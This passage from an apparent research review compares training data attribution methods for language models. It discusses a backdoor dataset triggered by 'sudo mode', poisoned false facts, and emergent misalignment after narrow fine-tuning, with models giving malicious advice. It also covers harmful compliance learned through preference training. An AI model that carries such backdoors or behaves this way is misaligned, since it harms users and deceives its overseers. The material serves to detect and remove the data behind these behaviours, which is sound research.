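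*DataInf* (2023), which introduced the method, sets the damping to a tenth of the average curvature over all the parameters in a layer. With 250 training examples, a LoRA matrix of 16,384 parameters has at most 250 nonzero curvatures, if the curvature is computed from the examples' gradients. Those 250 must then average at least 650 times the damping. This rough calculation suggests that an exact inverse would change the scores considerably.

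A simpler explanation for the match is that LiSSA failed. *DataInf* reports that LiSSA was numerically unstable on the same kind of task and gave the same results as the gradient dot product even after the researchers rescaled the gradients.

DataInf isn't very accurate either. Suppose two training gradients are at right angles, each with a squared length of 100, and the damping is 1. The average curvature along each gradient is 50, so the exact multiplier is 1/51, or about 0.02. DataInf instead averages 1/101 and 1, which gives about 0.5. The paper *DataInf* reports a test on RoBERTa, a smaller language model for which exact influence scores could be computed. The correlation with those scores was 0.64 for DataInf, 0.50 for the gradient dot product and 0.45 for LiSSA. These figures are for one dataset and the smallest adapter, and the correlation generally fell as the adapter grew.

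Li and colleagues tested fairly crude approximations of influence functions, not EK-FAC. *DataInf* describes applying EK-FAC to LoRA as not straightforward, though this was later done for the Controlled Attribution Benchmark. A better curvature approximation might not have put influence functions ahead of RepSim, since EK-FAC scored below RepSim on Jiao and colleagues' toxicity task. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues also found standard influence functions ineffective at finding harmful training records, and they propose scoring individual tokens instead.

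The second explanation is that it is unclear when fine-tuning has converged. Li and colleagues measured accuracy at checkpoints throughout fine-tuning. RepSim stayed accurate, while DataInf and the gradient dot product had low accuracy that fluctuated together. The researchers suggest that gradients stop pointing consistently towards a minimum as the model converges. Saturation is also possible, since training on the mixed datasets ran for up to 50 passes.

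Li and colleagues' third explanation, which they call the most fundamental, is that changes in a model's parameters need not correspond to changes in its behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on harmless data and on harmful data each moved the parameters by a distance of 0.13, but the rate of harmful answers changed by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless data and 90.71 points with the harmful data.

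This experiment doesn't test the influence formula, which counts only parameter movement that would change the query loss. Two updates can move the parameters the same distance, but only one of them may change that loss. A direct test would compare the predicted change in query loss with the actual change after retraining.

The paper also wrongly says that the influence formula applies directly to language models because their training loss is strongly convex. Cross-entropy is convex in the network's output scores, but not strongly, since adding the same number to every score leaves the loss unchanged. The formula requires strong convexity in the network's parameters, and the loss isn't convex in those at all. This mistake doesn't affect the measured accuracies, but it overstates what the formula guarantees for these models.

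### Opposite results on the same datasets

Grammars and MathQA come from *DataInf*, which reports very different results for a larger version of the same model. The table compares coverage in the two papers.

| Dataset | Method | *DataInf*, Llama-2-13B | Li and colleagues, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammars | Gradient dot product | 98.5% | 12.6% |
| | DataInf | 99.7% | 24.4% |
| MathQA | Gradient dot product | 25.8% | 85.1% |
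| | DataInf | 99.6% | 85.2% |

The gradient dot product did well on Grammars and badly on MathQA in one paper, and did the reverse in the other. *Outlier Gradient Analysis* (2024) repeated the test on the 13-billion-parameter model and found nearly the same coverage as *DataInf*, with 98.2% for the gradient dot product on Grammars and less than 25% on the mathematics problems. The disagreement is therefore probably due to the model or the fine-tuning settings. The near-chance results on Grammars are not a general property of influence functions.

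Li and colleagues suggest that DataInf's earlier success on MathQA came from matching gradients rather than from an accurate inverse Hessian. This explanation doesn't fit *DataInf*'s own results, in which gradient matching alone mostly failed.

### Long gradients and short answers

A year later, the same four researchers gave another reason for the failures. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that examples with short answers tend to have longer gradient vectors, because an example's gradient is an average over its tokens. A dot product grows with the length of the vectors, so it can favour short answers regardless of content. If the query's gradient has length 1, an example with a gradient of length 20 and a cosine of 0.05 with the query scores 1.0, while an example with a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 scores only 0.6. Many of the harmful answers were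 long lists of steps, so this bias could explain why the earlier accuracy was below chance.

The new tests use a dataset of 250 harmful examples mixed with 4,750 harmless ones, and similar datasets with a backdoor and with a false fact, that the symbol for silver is Na. The table shows the share of each method's top ten results that had the right label, for Llama-2-7B. LESS uses cosine similarity, which removes the effect of vector length. RepT, the paper's own method, joins the activations at the end of the prompt to the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first answer token, and compares the combined vectors by cosine similarity.

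| Method | Harmful data | Backdoor | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Influence function | 0.001 | 0.053 | 0.759 |
| TracIn | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0.722 |
| LESS | 0.904 | 0.121 | 0.363 |
| RepT | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.993 |

Removing the effect of gradient length therefore nearly solved the harmful-data task for the top ten examples, but among the top 100, the share for LESS fell to 0.425. For the false fact, LESS did worse than the plain influence function. No gradient method found the backdoor examples reliably, so gradient length can't be the whole explanation.

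### What a category label can show

Nobody measured the effect of the individual labelled examples in these tests, but there is a case for counting them as correct because, as a group, they clearly cause the behaviour. In Li and colleagues' first experiment, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 0.48% of test requests after fine-tuning on harmless data alone, and to 90.48% after fine-tuning on a mixture that included the 20 harmful examples. In their later work, the backdoor worked 0% of the time after clean fine-tuning and 99.2% of the time after poisoned fine-tuning. If a method's top 20 contains only harmless examples, deleting them would almost certainly leave the model unsafe, so the method would fail an investigator trying to repair it.

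But the harmful examples' effect as a group doesn't determine how individual examples should rank. The harmful examples may be largely interchangeable, like duplicated passages, so each could have a tiny leave-one-out effect. A harmless example could have as much effect on the exact words of one answer. For one query in the 2024 paper, a numbered list of steps for insider trading, RepSim's top result was a list of steps for identity theft, and DataInf's was a list of ways to recycle paper. RepSim's result is clearly more useful to an investigator, but the recycling example might have raised the probability of a numbered list. Kim and colleagues found that gradients depend heavily on the form of an answer. Only retraining without each example in turn would show which had more effect on the query.

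The labels are even less reliable with several triggers. Li and colleagues' sample data includes the same harmful request with five different triggers, and the answers are almost identical after the first few words. If one of these were the query, training on the other four would very likely raise the probability of its answer, but the test would count all four as wrong.

RepSim can find the right category without measuring influence. A model's activations represent what a text is about and what should come next, so two harmful requests can have similar activations even if training on one doesn't affect how the model responds to the other. The backdoor task is easier still, because the trigger "sudo mode" is in the prompt and a text search for it would find every correct example. Li and colleagues didn't include a word-matching baseline such as BM25.

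One possible control is to run RepSim on the model before fine-tuning. If RepSim still found the right examples, the test would not be measuring what the model had learned from them. The scores might still be useful for predicting retraining, however. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that attribution scores from models not trained on the target data could still be informative.

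*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the same-class test to check whether an explanation would seem plausible to a user, not to measure influence. A user would hardly accept a picture of a dog as the reason for classifying another picture as a cat. Across the paper's experiments with small classifiers, the top-ranked example had the right class on average 37% of the time for influence functions, 89% for the cosine of last-layer activations and 99.6% for the cosine of gradients.

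Gradient cosine does so well partly because the gradient contains the label. For a logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that

$$\cos(\nabla L_m, \nabla L_q) = \cos(r_m, r_q)\,\cos(x_m, x_q),$$

where $x$ is the input and $r$ is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer (1 for the right class and 0 for the others). If two examples have the same class, every entry of $r_m$ has the same sign as the matching entry of $r_q$, so the first cosine can't be negative. With only two classes, it is always 1 for examples of the same class and −1 for examples of different classes. Gradient cosine would therefore tend to pass the test even if removing the top-ranked example had no effect.

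Li and colleagues' best causal evidence comes from a different experiment. For each validation query, they took the training examples that a method ranked highest, combined these into a smaller dataset and fine-tuned a new model on it. On Emotion and Grammars, RepSim's selections produced more accurate models than the influence methods' selections did. On MathQA, all the selections did about as well as the full dataset.

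This shows that training on the data RepSim chose taught those tasks better, but not that the original model depended on those examples, since many different subsets could teach the same task. Variety may also have helped RepSim. A method that returns the same few examples with large gradients for every query would produce a small, repetitive dataset.

### Removing similar examples from text classifiers

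In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) compared similarity with influence functions by removing training data. They fine-tuned BERT to classify sentences as positive or negative (SST-2) and to judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). For each of 50 test examples, they removed the 50 or 500 training examples a method ranked highest, retrained BERT and measured how much the probability of the model's original prediction fell.

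| Method | SST-2, top 50 | SST-2, top 500 | MNLI, top 50 | MNLI, top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Activation similarity (cosine) | 0.072 | 0.430 | 0.088 | 0.306 |
| Activation similarity (distance) | 0.028 | 0.540 | 0.102 | 0.266 |
| Influence function | 0.054 | 0.526 | 0.042 | 0.407 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 0.516 | 0.022 | 0.446 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.082 | 0.528 | 0.030 | 0.279 |

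Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that no approach was clearly better on SST-2. On MNLI, when they removed 50 examples, similarity did better than the influence function, which was no better than random. When they removed 500, the influence function and the gradient dot product did better than similarity. Similarity was therefore competitive when examples were actually removed, although they warn that nothing guarantees it reflects influence.

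The near tie on SST-2 is less surprising given that the influence and gradient scores in this experiment were computed only for the model's last linear layer. For that layer, as in Hanawa and colleagues' logistic regression, the gradient dot product equals the dot product of two examples' activations times the dot product of their prediction errors. The gradient methods therefore also used activation similarity, along with information about the labels.

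Another of their experiments suggests that activations capture more than general text similarity. Models trained on MNLI often wrongly predict that one sentence follows from another just because the two share many words. For queries with this mistake, the examples ranked highest by the fine-tuned model's activations had an average word overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.39 for a general sentence encoder and 0.40 for random examples. The fine-tuned activations seem to reflect a shortcut the model learned. Gradient cosine did about as well, at 0.55, but the influence function reached only 0.43.

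### Scoring representations by retraining

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, ran both kinds of test on the same datasets. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 100 random subsets of each dataset to measure the LDS. They also checked whether the top-ranked example had the same label as the query. The label was the task type for FLAN, the source dataset for Tulu, and safe or unsafe for SafeRLHF. Each cell below gives the LDS, then the share of queries with a matching label.

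| Method | FLAN | Tulu | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGRA, 1,152 numbers per example | 0.13, 72% | 0.10, 77% | 0.25, 78% |
| LoGRA, 18,432 numbers per example | 0.20, 85% | 0.15, 86% | 0.27, 83% |
| GTE-Small | 0.01, 51% | 0.01, 77% | 0.27, 91% |
| AirRep | 0.21, 86% | 0.15, 88% | 0.46, 87% |

GTE-Small is a general text-embedding model that uses no information from the model under study. On Tulu, it matched labels at the same rate as the smaller version of LoGRA, but its LDS was 0.01 against LoGRA's 0.10. On SafeRLHF, GTE-Small matched labels more often than any other method, but AirRep had a much higher LDS. How often a method matches labels is therefore a poor guide to how well it predicts the results of retraining.

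The SafeRLHF results also give Li and colleagues some support. GTE-Small predicted the results of retraining there as accurately as the larger version of LoGRA, even though it was almost useless on the other two datasets. This is probably because training on a subset with more unsafe answers makes other unsafe answers more probable, so much of an example's influence comes from its category. But the model's own last-layer activations, which are closer to what RepSim uses, had an LDS of only 0.12 on SafeRLHF and 0.04 on average over four datasets. That fits the LDS of 0.01 for RepSim on GPT-2 in the LoRIF experiments.

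AirRep, Sun and colleagues' own method, learns its representations from retraining results. They fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples each and recorded its loss on held-out examples. They then trained an encoder, starting from GTE-Small, to predict which of two subsets would give the lower loss on a query $q$. The score for a subset $S$ is

$$f(q,S) = E(q)^{\top}\sum_{m\in S}\alpha_m E(m), \qquad \alpha_m = \frac{\exp|E(q)^{\top}E(m)|}{\sum_{j\in S}\exp|E(q)^{\top}E(j)|},$$

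where $E$ is the encoder's output. The weights $\alpha_m$ give more importance to the few examples most strongly related to the query, so the score is not a simple sum of fixed scores.

AirRep had an average LDS of 0.26 on four datasets that Sun and colleagues kept out of the encoder's training, compared with 0.18 for the larger version of LoGRA and 0.08 for GTE-Small. Without the weights, AirRep's LDS was 0.20, so training the encoder brought it roughly level with LoGRA, and the weighting accounts for most of its lead. The same encoder also did about as well as the best gradient methods at predicting the results of retraining models with up to seven billion parameters. Representation similarity can therefore predict the effects of fine-tuning data, but in these experiments it did so consistently only after the encoder had learned from thousands of retrained models.

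## Removing top-ranked text and retraining: loss and behaviour

Someone who uses attribution to repair a model will usually delete the training examples at the top of the ranking and train again. The same procedure also tests the ranking:

1. Score every training example for a query, or for a set of queries that show the behaviour.
2. Delete the highest-ranked examples, either a fixed number or a fixed share.
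3. Retrain from the same starting point with the same settings, ideally with several seeds.
4. Measure the change in loss or behaviour, and compare it with the change after deleting equally many random examples.

The removal experiments on FTRACE-TREX applied this test to facts. Other researchers have applied it to loss on ordinary text and to behaviours such as giving harmful advice.

Removing the top-ranked text and retraining tests the top of the ranking. The LDS mostly misses this part because a random subset leaves out only some of the top examples, along with many others.

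Random deletion controls for the effect of having less data, but not for other ways the top-ranked examples might differ from the rest. They might be unusually long, or they might teach a general skill that many behaviours depend on. Researchers can check for these effects by keeping the number of training steps constant and by measuring behaviours that shouldn't change.

A method can also fail this test even if its ranking is accurate. Near-duplicates further down the list may have the same effect on the model as the removed text, or the behaviour may depend on the whole dataset. If no deletion of that size would have changed the behaviour, even a perfect method would do no better than random deletion. A failure therefore counts against a method only if removing some other set of the same size would have changed the behaviour.

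### Tests on text loss

Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to score individual tokens. They took a seven-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered biosecurity material out of its pretraining data, and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly text related to hazardous knowledge. The query was the model's performance on a multiple-choice biosecurity test. Retraining without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked highest raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% were removed.

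The ratio of 21 is large, but a loss increase of 0.062 lowers the typical probability of a right answer by only about 6%. If the effects of tokens simply added up, the random result would imply that all the tokens together lowered the loss by about 0.03. The top tenth would then have lowered it by about twice that amount, and the rest would have raised it on balance. This is consistent with the negative scores MAGIC gave many tokens. Redundancy could also explain the ratio, since random deletion leaves other text on every topic.

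Heo and colleagues ran a removal test on GPT-2 for their one-bit method, which stores little more than the sign of each number in a compressed gradient. They divided WikiText-2 into blocks of 512 tokens, added up each block's influence on 50 validation blocks, and deleted between 50 and 300 of the top-ranked blocks. The outcome was the change in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on the same 50 validation blocks. With $b$ blocks deleted and five seeds $s$, it is

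$$\Delta \text{PPL}(b) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s}\big[\text{PPL}_s(b) - \text{PPL}_s(0)\big].$$

Deleting the blocks chosen by the one-bit method raised perplexity more than deleting those chosen by other compression methods. The one-bit method also had higher LDS values for the same amount of storage, so it was the best way to compress gradients on both tests. Because the ranking summed influence over 50 validation blocks, this experiment doesn't show how well the method traces a single output to training text.

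*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* uses removal to check tail-patch scores. Its attribution method, DABGO, separately trains two copies of the finished model for ten steps each, one to make the query text more probable and the other to make it less probable. It scores each training block by the absolute difference between the block's losses under the two resulting models. This assumes that influence is roughly mutual, so if learning the query changes the loss on a block, learning the block changed the loss on the query.

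The researchers trained a GPT-2-style model from scratch on two million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg, an online library. In the tail-patch test, one training step on DABGO's top 20 blocks changed the probability of a generated passage by 471% on average. The figure was 259% for Gecko, 104% for BM25, 61% for TrackStar and 43% for random blocks. For four generated passages, the researchers also deleted each method's top 20, 50 or 100 blocks and retrained the model from scratch. Removing DABGO's blocks raised the loss on these passages the most.

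DABGO therefore came first on both measures, which gives the tail-patch score some support. But four passages is a very small sample, and the retraining comparison has no random-deletion baseline, so we can't tell how much of the rise in loss is training noise. DABGO also scores blocks without regard to sign, so its top 20 may include some that made the passage less probable. Deleting those should lower the loss.

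Overlap between blocks is a further problem in this experiment. Each 256-token block starts 128 tokens after the one before, so nearly every token appears in two blocks. Deleting one block leaves all its words in the training set, divided between its neighbours. If a method's top 20 includes neighbouring blocks, deleting them removes some text completely and could raise the loss more than deleting 20 separate passages picked by another method, even if the first method is no better at estimating the influence of a single block.

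### Deleting the bad half of a fine-tuning set

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after narrow fine-tuning. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Researchers often use emergent misalignment to test attribution because they know which examples caused the behaviour.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless and the other half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong answers to arithmetic problems. Another language model rated the fine-tuned models' answers for "evil" and sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery or agreement.

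Concept Influence keeps the inverse Hessian but replaces the gradient of a query's loss with the gradient of the model's activation along a direction that represents a trait such as "evil". This is meant to make the scores depend less on the exact words of one answer. Vector Filter, a much simpler method, scores each training example by how strongly its activations point in that direction, without any gradients.

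In every setting, deleting the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could produce a more "evil" model than training on the whole mixture. On insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, and training on the selected subset gave about ten times that. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Vector Filter was often competitive and about 20 times faster, but sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic data.

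These results show that the rankings can guide useful deletions. But, as in the tests with labelled data, a method could do well just by separating the bad half from the harmless half, and Vector Filter doesn't even need the fine-tuned model.

Rosser and Lee reported a similar test with a random control in a 2026 post on the AI Alignment Forum. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations and used several methods to choose 6,000 examples to delete.

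| Examples chosen by | Share of the financial advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| True labels | 100% | 0.0% |

The activation method compares how fine-tuning changed the model's activations on each training example with how it changed them on queries that show the behaviour. The probe is a simple classifier trained on activations from artificial examples of good and bad answers.

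Each rate comes from about 800 answers, so the difference between EK-FAC and random choice is about one standard error, even if we ignore training noise. EK-FAC also removed more of the financial advice than the activation method did, yet left twice as much misalignment. If that isn't noise, some bad examples must matter much more than others, and EK-FAC missed many of the important ones.

### Ranking examples that are all bad

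In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) designed a test that an attribution method can't pass by separating good examples from bad, because all 5,900 training examples gave bad advice (on careers, cars or education, depending on the dataset). They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, and measured how often it gave misaligned answers to 44 questions.

For each question, they sampled ten answers from the misaligned model and scored them with a judge model. They combined the answers' gradients, weighting each by how far its score fell above or below the average for that question. This cancels much of what good and bad answers share, such as the topic or that both give advice.

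They retrained each reduced dataset 12 times, with four initializations and three data orders. These are the approximate results for career advice:

| 20% of examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random 20% | 45% |
| Most influential, by EK-FAC | 40% |
| Least influential, by EK-FAC | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, by WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful, by WildGuard | 47% |

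The effect is modest but hard to explain without influence. WildGuard, the safety classifier from the toxicity experiments, captured only part of the effect. Repeating some of the remaining data to keep the number of training steps constant made almost no difference. Gradient cosine did nearly as well as EK-FAC, so the curvature correction added little here.

Paulo and colleagues also divided the data into ten equal groups by influence and trained a model on each. The model trained on the top group had a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than one trained on a random tenth of the data, and the model trained on the bottom group had a rate about 20 points lower. Between these groups, the rate mostly fell as influence decreased, so the scores were informative across the whole dataset, not just at its extremes.

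The best evidence that these scores measure influence comes from using one model's scores to filter another's training data. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's training data with scores computed from Qwen or Llama models, the gap between the effects of removing the most and the least influential examples was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. If the scores depended only on the text, we would not expect OLMo's own gradients to work better.

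The scores may partly reflect how well an example teaches the narrow task. Models trained on the least influential 20% of examples gave bad advice within the training domain just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset. Removing influential examples might therefore reduce misalignment partly because the model learns less from the remaining examples. This would still be a real effect of the data, but it would not be specific to general misalignment.

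### Harmful compliance after preference training

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studies a behaviour that arose unintentionally during the training of OLMo 2 7B. The model usually refused harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning, but after a later stage called direct preference optimization (DPO), it often complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. DPO trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the accepted response more probable relative to the rejected one.

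For each of 150 harmful requests, the researchers subtracted the activations for the earlier model's refusal from those for the DPO model's compliant answer. They averaged these differences into a single probe vector, which represents the behaviour. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the accepted one. The pair's score is the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe vector.

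Deleting the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs, about 8%, and repeating DPO cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%. Scores on tests of mathematics, instruction following and excessive refusal did not fall, so the model hadn't simply become worse at everything. With 30,000 pairs deleted, the probe did better than a language-model judge, a version of LESS adapted to DPO, and random deletion, but for the smallest deletion tested, the judge and LESS both did better than the probe.

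The top-ranked pairs show why removal worked. In each of the top five, the accepted response complied with an offensive request and the rejected one refused, while in the bottom five this was reversed. The dataset therefore contained pairs favouring compliance and pairs favouring refusal, and deleting some of the former left a larger share of the latter. Many of the compliant responses may also have come from a few sources. Twenty language models had generated the data, and omitting the output of the worst four reduced the behaviour by 84%.

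Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%. This is a different test from deletion, because the swapped pairs train the model to refuse.

### A broad fine-tuning set

Rosser and Lee then applied the methods from their financial-advice test to a general fine-tuning set. They trained a LoRA adapter for an earlier version of OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data for OLMo 3's reasoning model. They looked for the source of seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, assuring users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

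For each behaviour and method, the researchers deleted the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples and retrained the model. On most behaviours, no method did better than random deletion. Only refusal fell clearly, and the probe and the judge worked best for it.

About 50 of the examples (fewer than 0.2%) contained both "valid" and a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Deleting the 2,500 top-ranked examples and retraining still didn't reduce how often the model told users their feelings were valid.

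Deleting the text that the probe ranked highest for references to ethical frameworks reduced that behaviour, but only as a side effect. The retrained model resembled the earlier version on every other behaviour too, apparently because fine-tuning had failed to turn it into an assistant. Comparing the result with random deletion alone would not have revealed this.

The judge's instructions were to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging, which may have been a poor way to find the sources of bold text or liberal answers. The starting model also often went off task, giving a usable answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after fine-tuning. Some of the measured change in behaviour may therefore just be the model learning to answer questions.

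The result for bold text is particularly uncertain. Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markers from training examples and found that the retrained model used bold just as often. A reader who tried a quick replication with an AI model's help reported in the comments that stripping them from the right examples did reduce bold use, but stripping them from the coding examples alone did not. The starting model in that replication used bold in 69% of its answers, compared with 29% in Rosser and Lee's experiment, possibly because the questions were different. The reader warned that the replication could contain subtle errors.

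Other commenters pointed out that the stage before fine-tuning already included a lot of similar data. Rosser and Lee had tried to address this by repeating the deletions for two behaviours with a model that hadn't been through that stage. Deletion worked somewhat better on that model, especially for validating feelings, which partly supports the objection, but it still worked less well than they had expected.

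### Adding or rewriting the attributed text

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested attributed documents by training on them instead of deleting them. They found features linked to misalignment using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features. One of these features responds to attempts to turn a chatbot "evil", and artificially increasing it made 62% of a model's answers misaligned.

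They then searched a million web documents for those that activated such features most strongly. Many of the top documents were about villains, domination or coercion. Fine-tuning on a feature's top 1,000 documents made the model use that feature more in 21 of 23 cases. But it did not make the models coherently misaligned, even after another language model cleaned up the documents and paired each with a suitable question. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

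Training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote using the same documents as inspiration had more effect. Up to 10.4% of that Gemma model's answers were then misaligned, with fewer than 10% incoherent. With pairs based on random documents, 4.0% were misaligned at the same learning rate. The effect therefore depended on both the content of the attributed documents and the form in which it was presented.

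This result shows that a document can strongly activate a feature without being enough to produce the behaviour that the feature controls. Scores based on activations may therefore need a training test even when the top-ranked documents look convincing. The result doesn't rule out that the documents had an influence during pretraining, because Vetter and colleagues didn't know whether the models had seen them, and a short fine-tuning run on web text approximates pretraining poorly.

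Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared deleting fine-tuning examples with changing their content. They studied abstention (declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer) in four models with one to seven billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to rank the examples by their influence on 300 abstention queries, and selected the top and bottom 2.5%.

Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak, unstable effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Other weights didn't help. But keeping the prompts and replacing the responses with abstentions made the models abstain more often, while replacing them with responses that encouraged answering made the models abstain less often. Both effects were much larger than the effect of rewriting random examples.

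The contrast has a simple first-order explanation. Let $c(x, y)$ be the amount that training on response $y$ to prompt $x$ adds to the behaviour. The changes from deleting the example and from replacing $y$ with $y'$ are then approximately

$$\text{deletion: } -c(x,y), \qquad \text{rewriting: } c(x,y') - c(x,y).$$

If the model would have given response $y$ anyway, that response's gradient is small and $c(x,y)$ is close to zero, so deleting the example has almost no effect. An unexpected response $y'$ to the same prompt has a large gradient and can have a large effect. Rewriting the example can therefore succeed even when the original had almost no influence.

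Rewriting the selected examples had more effect than rewriting random ones, so the scores identified useful prompts. One of the selected prompts asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and in the original response the model compared them confidently. Teaching the model to abstain on prompts like this should affect its answers to similar questions. But Luo and colleagues say that rewriting should not be read as a test of what influence functions predict. Only the deletion and reweighting experiments test that, and their results were mostly negative.

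### Why removal works for some behaviours

Whether removing top-ranked text changes a behaviour seems to depend mostly on how much of the data causes it. When Rosser and Lee trained their model on coding problems alone, most of the seven behaviours still appeared, but refusal did not increase. It returned when they added back the examples that the probe or the judge had ranked highest for refusal. Refusal therefore depended on a limited part of the data, which a method could find and delete. The other behaviours apparently didn't need any particular part.

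Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned to act like a typical assistant, and that almost any fine-tuning on assistant data would bring out the whole set of habits. Alternatively, weak evidence for each habit may be spread over all the data. The coding experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations. Deletion would be ineffective in either case, so the failures on these behaviours are weak evidence against the attribution methods.

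Redundancy can have the same effect even when the cause is narrow. Paulo and colleagues found that a random 5% of their 5,900 bad-advice examples, about 300, was enough to reach roughly the full rate of misalignment. If all the examples were equally effective and misalignment grew with their number $n$ in proportion to $1 - e^{-n/100}$, 300 examples would produce 95% of the full effect. Deleting 20% of the 5,900 would then have no measurable effect, and halving the misalignment would require deleting all but 69.

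Under this assumption, the changes that Paulo and colleagues measured after deleting 20% could only come from differences between the examples. This makes the result more impressive as a test of attribution, but less useful for repairing a model, because removing the misalignment would require deleting nearly all the bad advice. A good classifier would probably do that better than an influence ranking. In Rosser and Lee's mixed dataset, the judge removed all but 163 of the 6,000 bad examples, and no misalignment remained.

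Removal also works better when the remaining data trains the opposite behaviour. In Goodfire's dataset, other pairs trained the model to refuse, so deleting 8% of the data could make it refuse more often. In Paulo and colleagues' dataset, all the remaining examples still trained the model to give bad advice.

The size of the deletion also matters, but a larger deletion isn't always a better test. Luo and colleagues deleted 2.5% of a broad dataset, which may have been too little for any ranking to have a visible effect. After a large deletion, the model may lose the behaviour just because it has too little data left. When Rosser and Lee deleted increasing numbers of examples for presenting both sides, the behaviour declined about as fast with the judge's choices as with random ones.

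## Pretraining with a property filtered out beforehand

The removal tests in the previous section started with a ranking and deleted the text at the top. Researchers can also work in the opposite order. They delete some text first, confirm that this changes what the model learns, and then check whether an attribution method points to the deleted text. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) does this for pretraining:

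1. Choose a property that a filter can detect, such as a grammatical construction or a statement of a fact. Split the corpus into sentences with the property and sentences without it.
2. Pretrain one model on the whole corpus and another on only the sentences without the property.
3. Give both models a correct sentence and one or more incorrect versions of it. Keep the queries for which the full model finds the correct version most probable and the filtered model doesn't.
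4. Rank the training sentences for each of these queries and calculate what share of the top ten have the property. This share is the precision at ten.

The tests with labelled fine-tuning data used labels as a proxy for influence. In this design, retraining gives direct evidence that the filtered-out sentences matter as a group, but it doesn't show which of them matter or rule out that other sentences matter too.

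Even a perfect method could therefore score badly. Suppose the full model gives the correct version a log-probability 1 higher than the incorrect version. If 1,000 filtered-out sentences each raise this difference by 0.003, filtering lowers it to −2, and the query passes step 3. But if ten of the remaining sentences each raise it by 0.02, an accurate ranking would put those ten first, so its precision would be zero.

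### Four grammatical constructions

Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. The largest model had 356 million parameters. They filtered out one construction at a time and trained a new model from scratch for each. The table shows the results for 5.6 billion tokens. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

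| Construction | Correct and incorrect versions | Full model | Filtered model | Queries kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 of 1,000 |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 of 1,000 |
| Wh-islands | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 of 1,000 |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 of 100 |

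Negative polarity items are words such as "anymore" and "ever" that usually need a negation or a question to be grammatical.

They then ranked a sample of five million training sentences with gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, the simpler form of EK-FAC. In a smaller comparison, K-FAC and EK-FAC gave almost the same rankings. All three methods used cosines, so sentences with long gradients had no advantage. This is the precision at ten:

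| Construction | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| Negative polarity items | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Wh-islands | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| Reflexives | 12% | 20% | 30% |

K-FAC was the best of the three on every construction, which agrees with the finding that better curvature estimates predict retraining more accurately. BM25 did worse than the best attribution method on existential "there" and negative polarity items and about as well on wh-islands, and it had a perfect score on reflexives.

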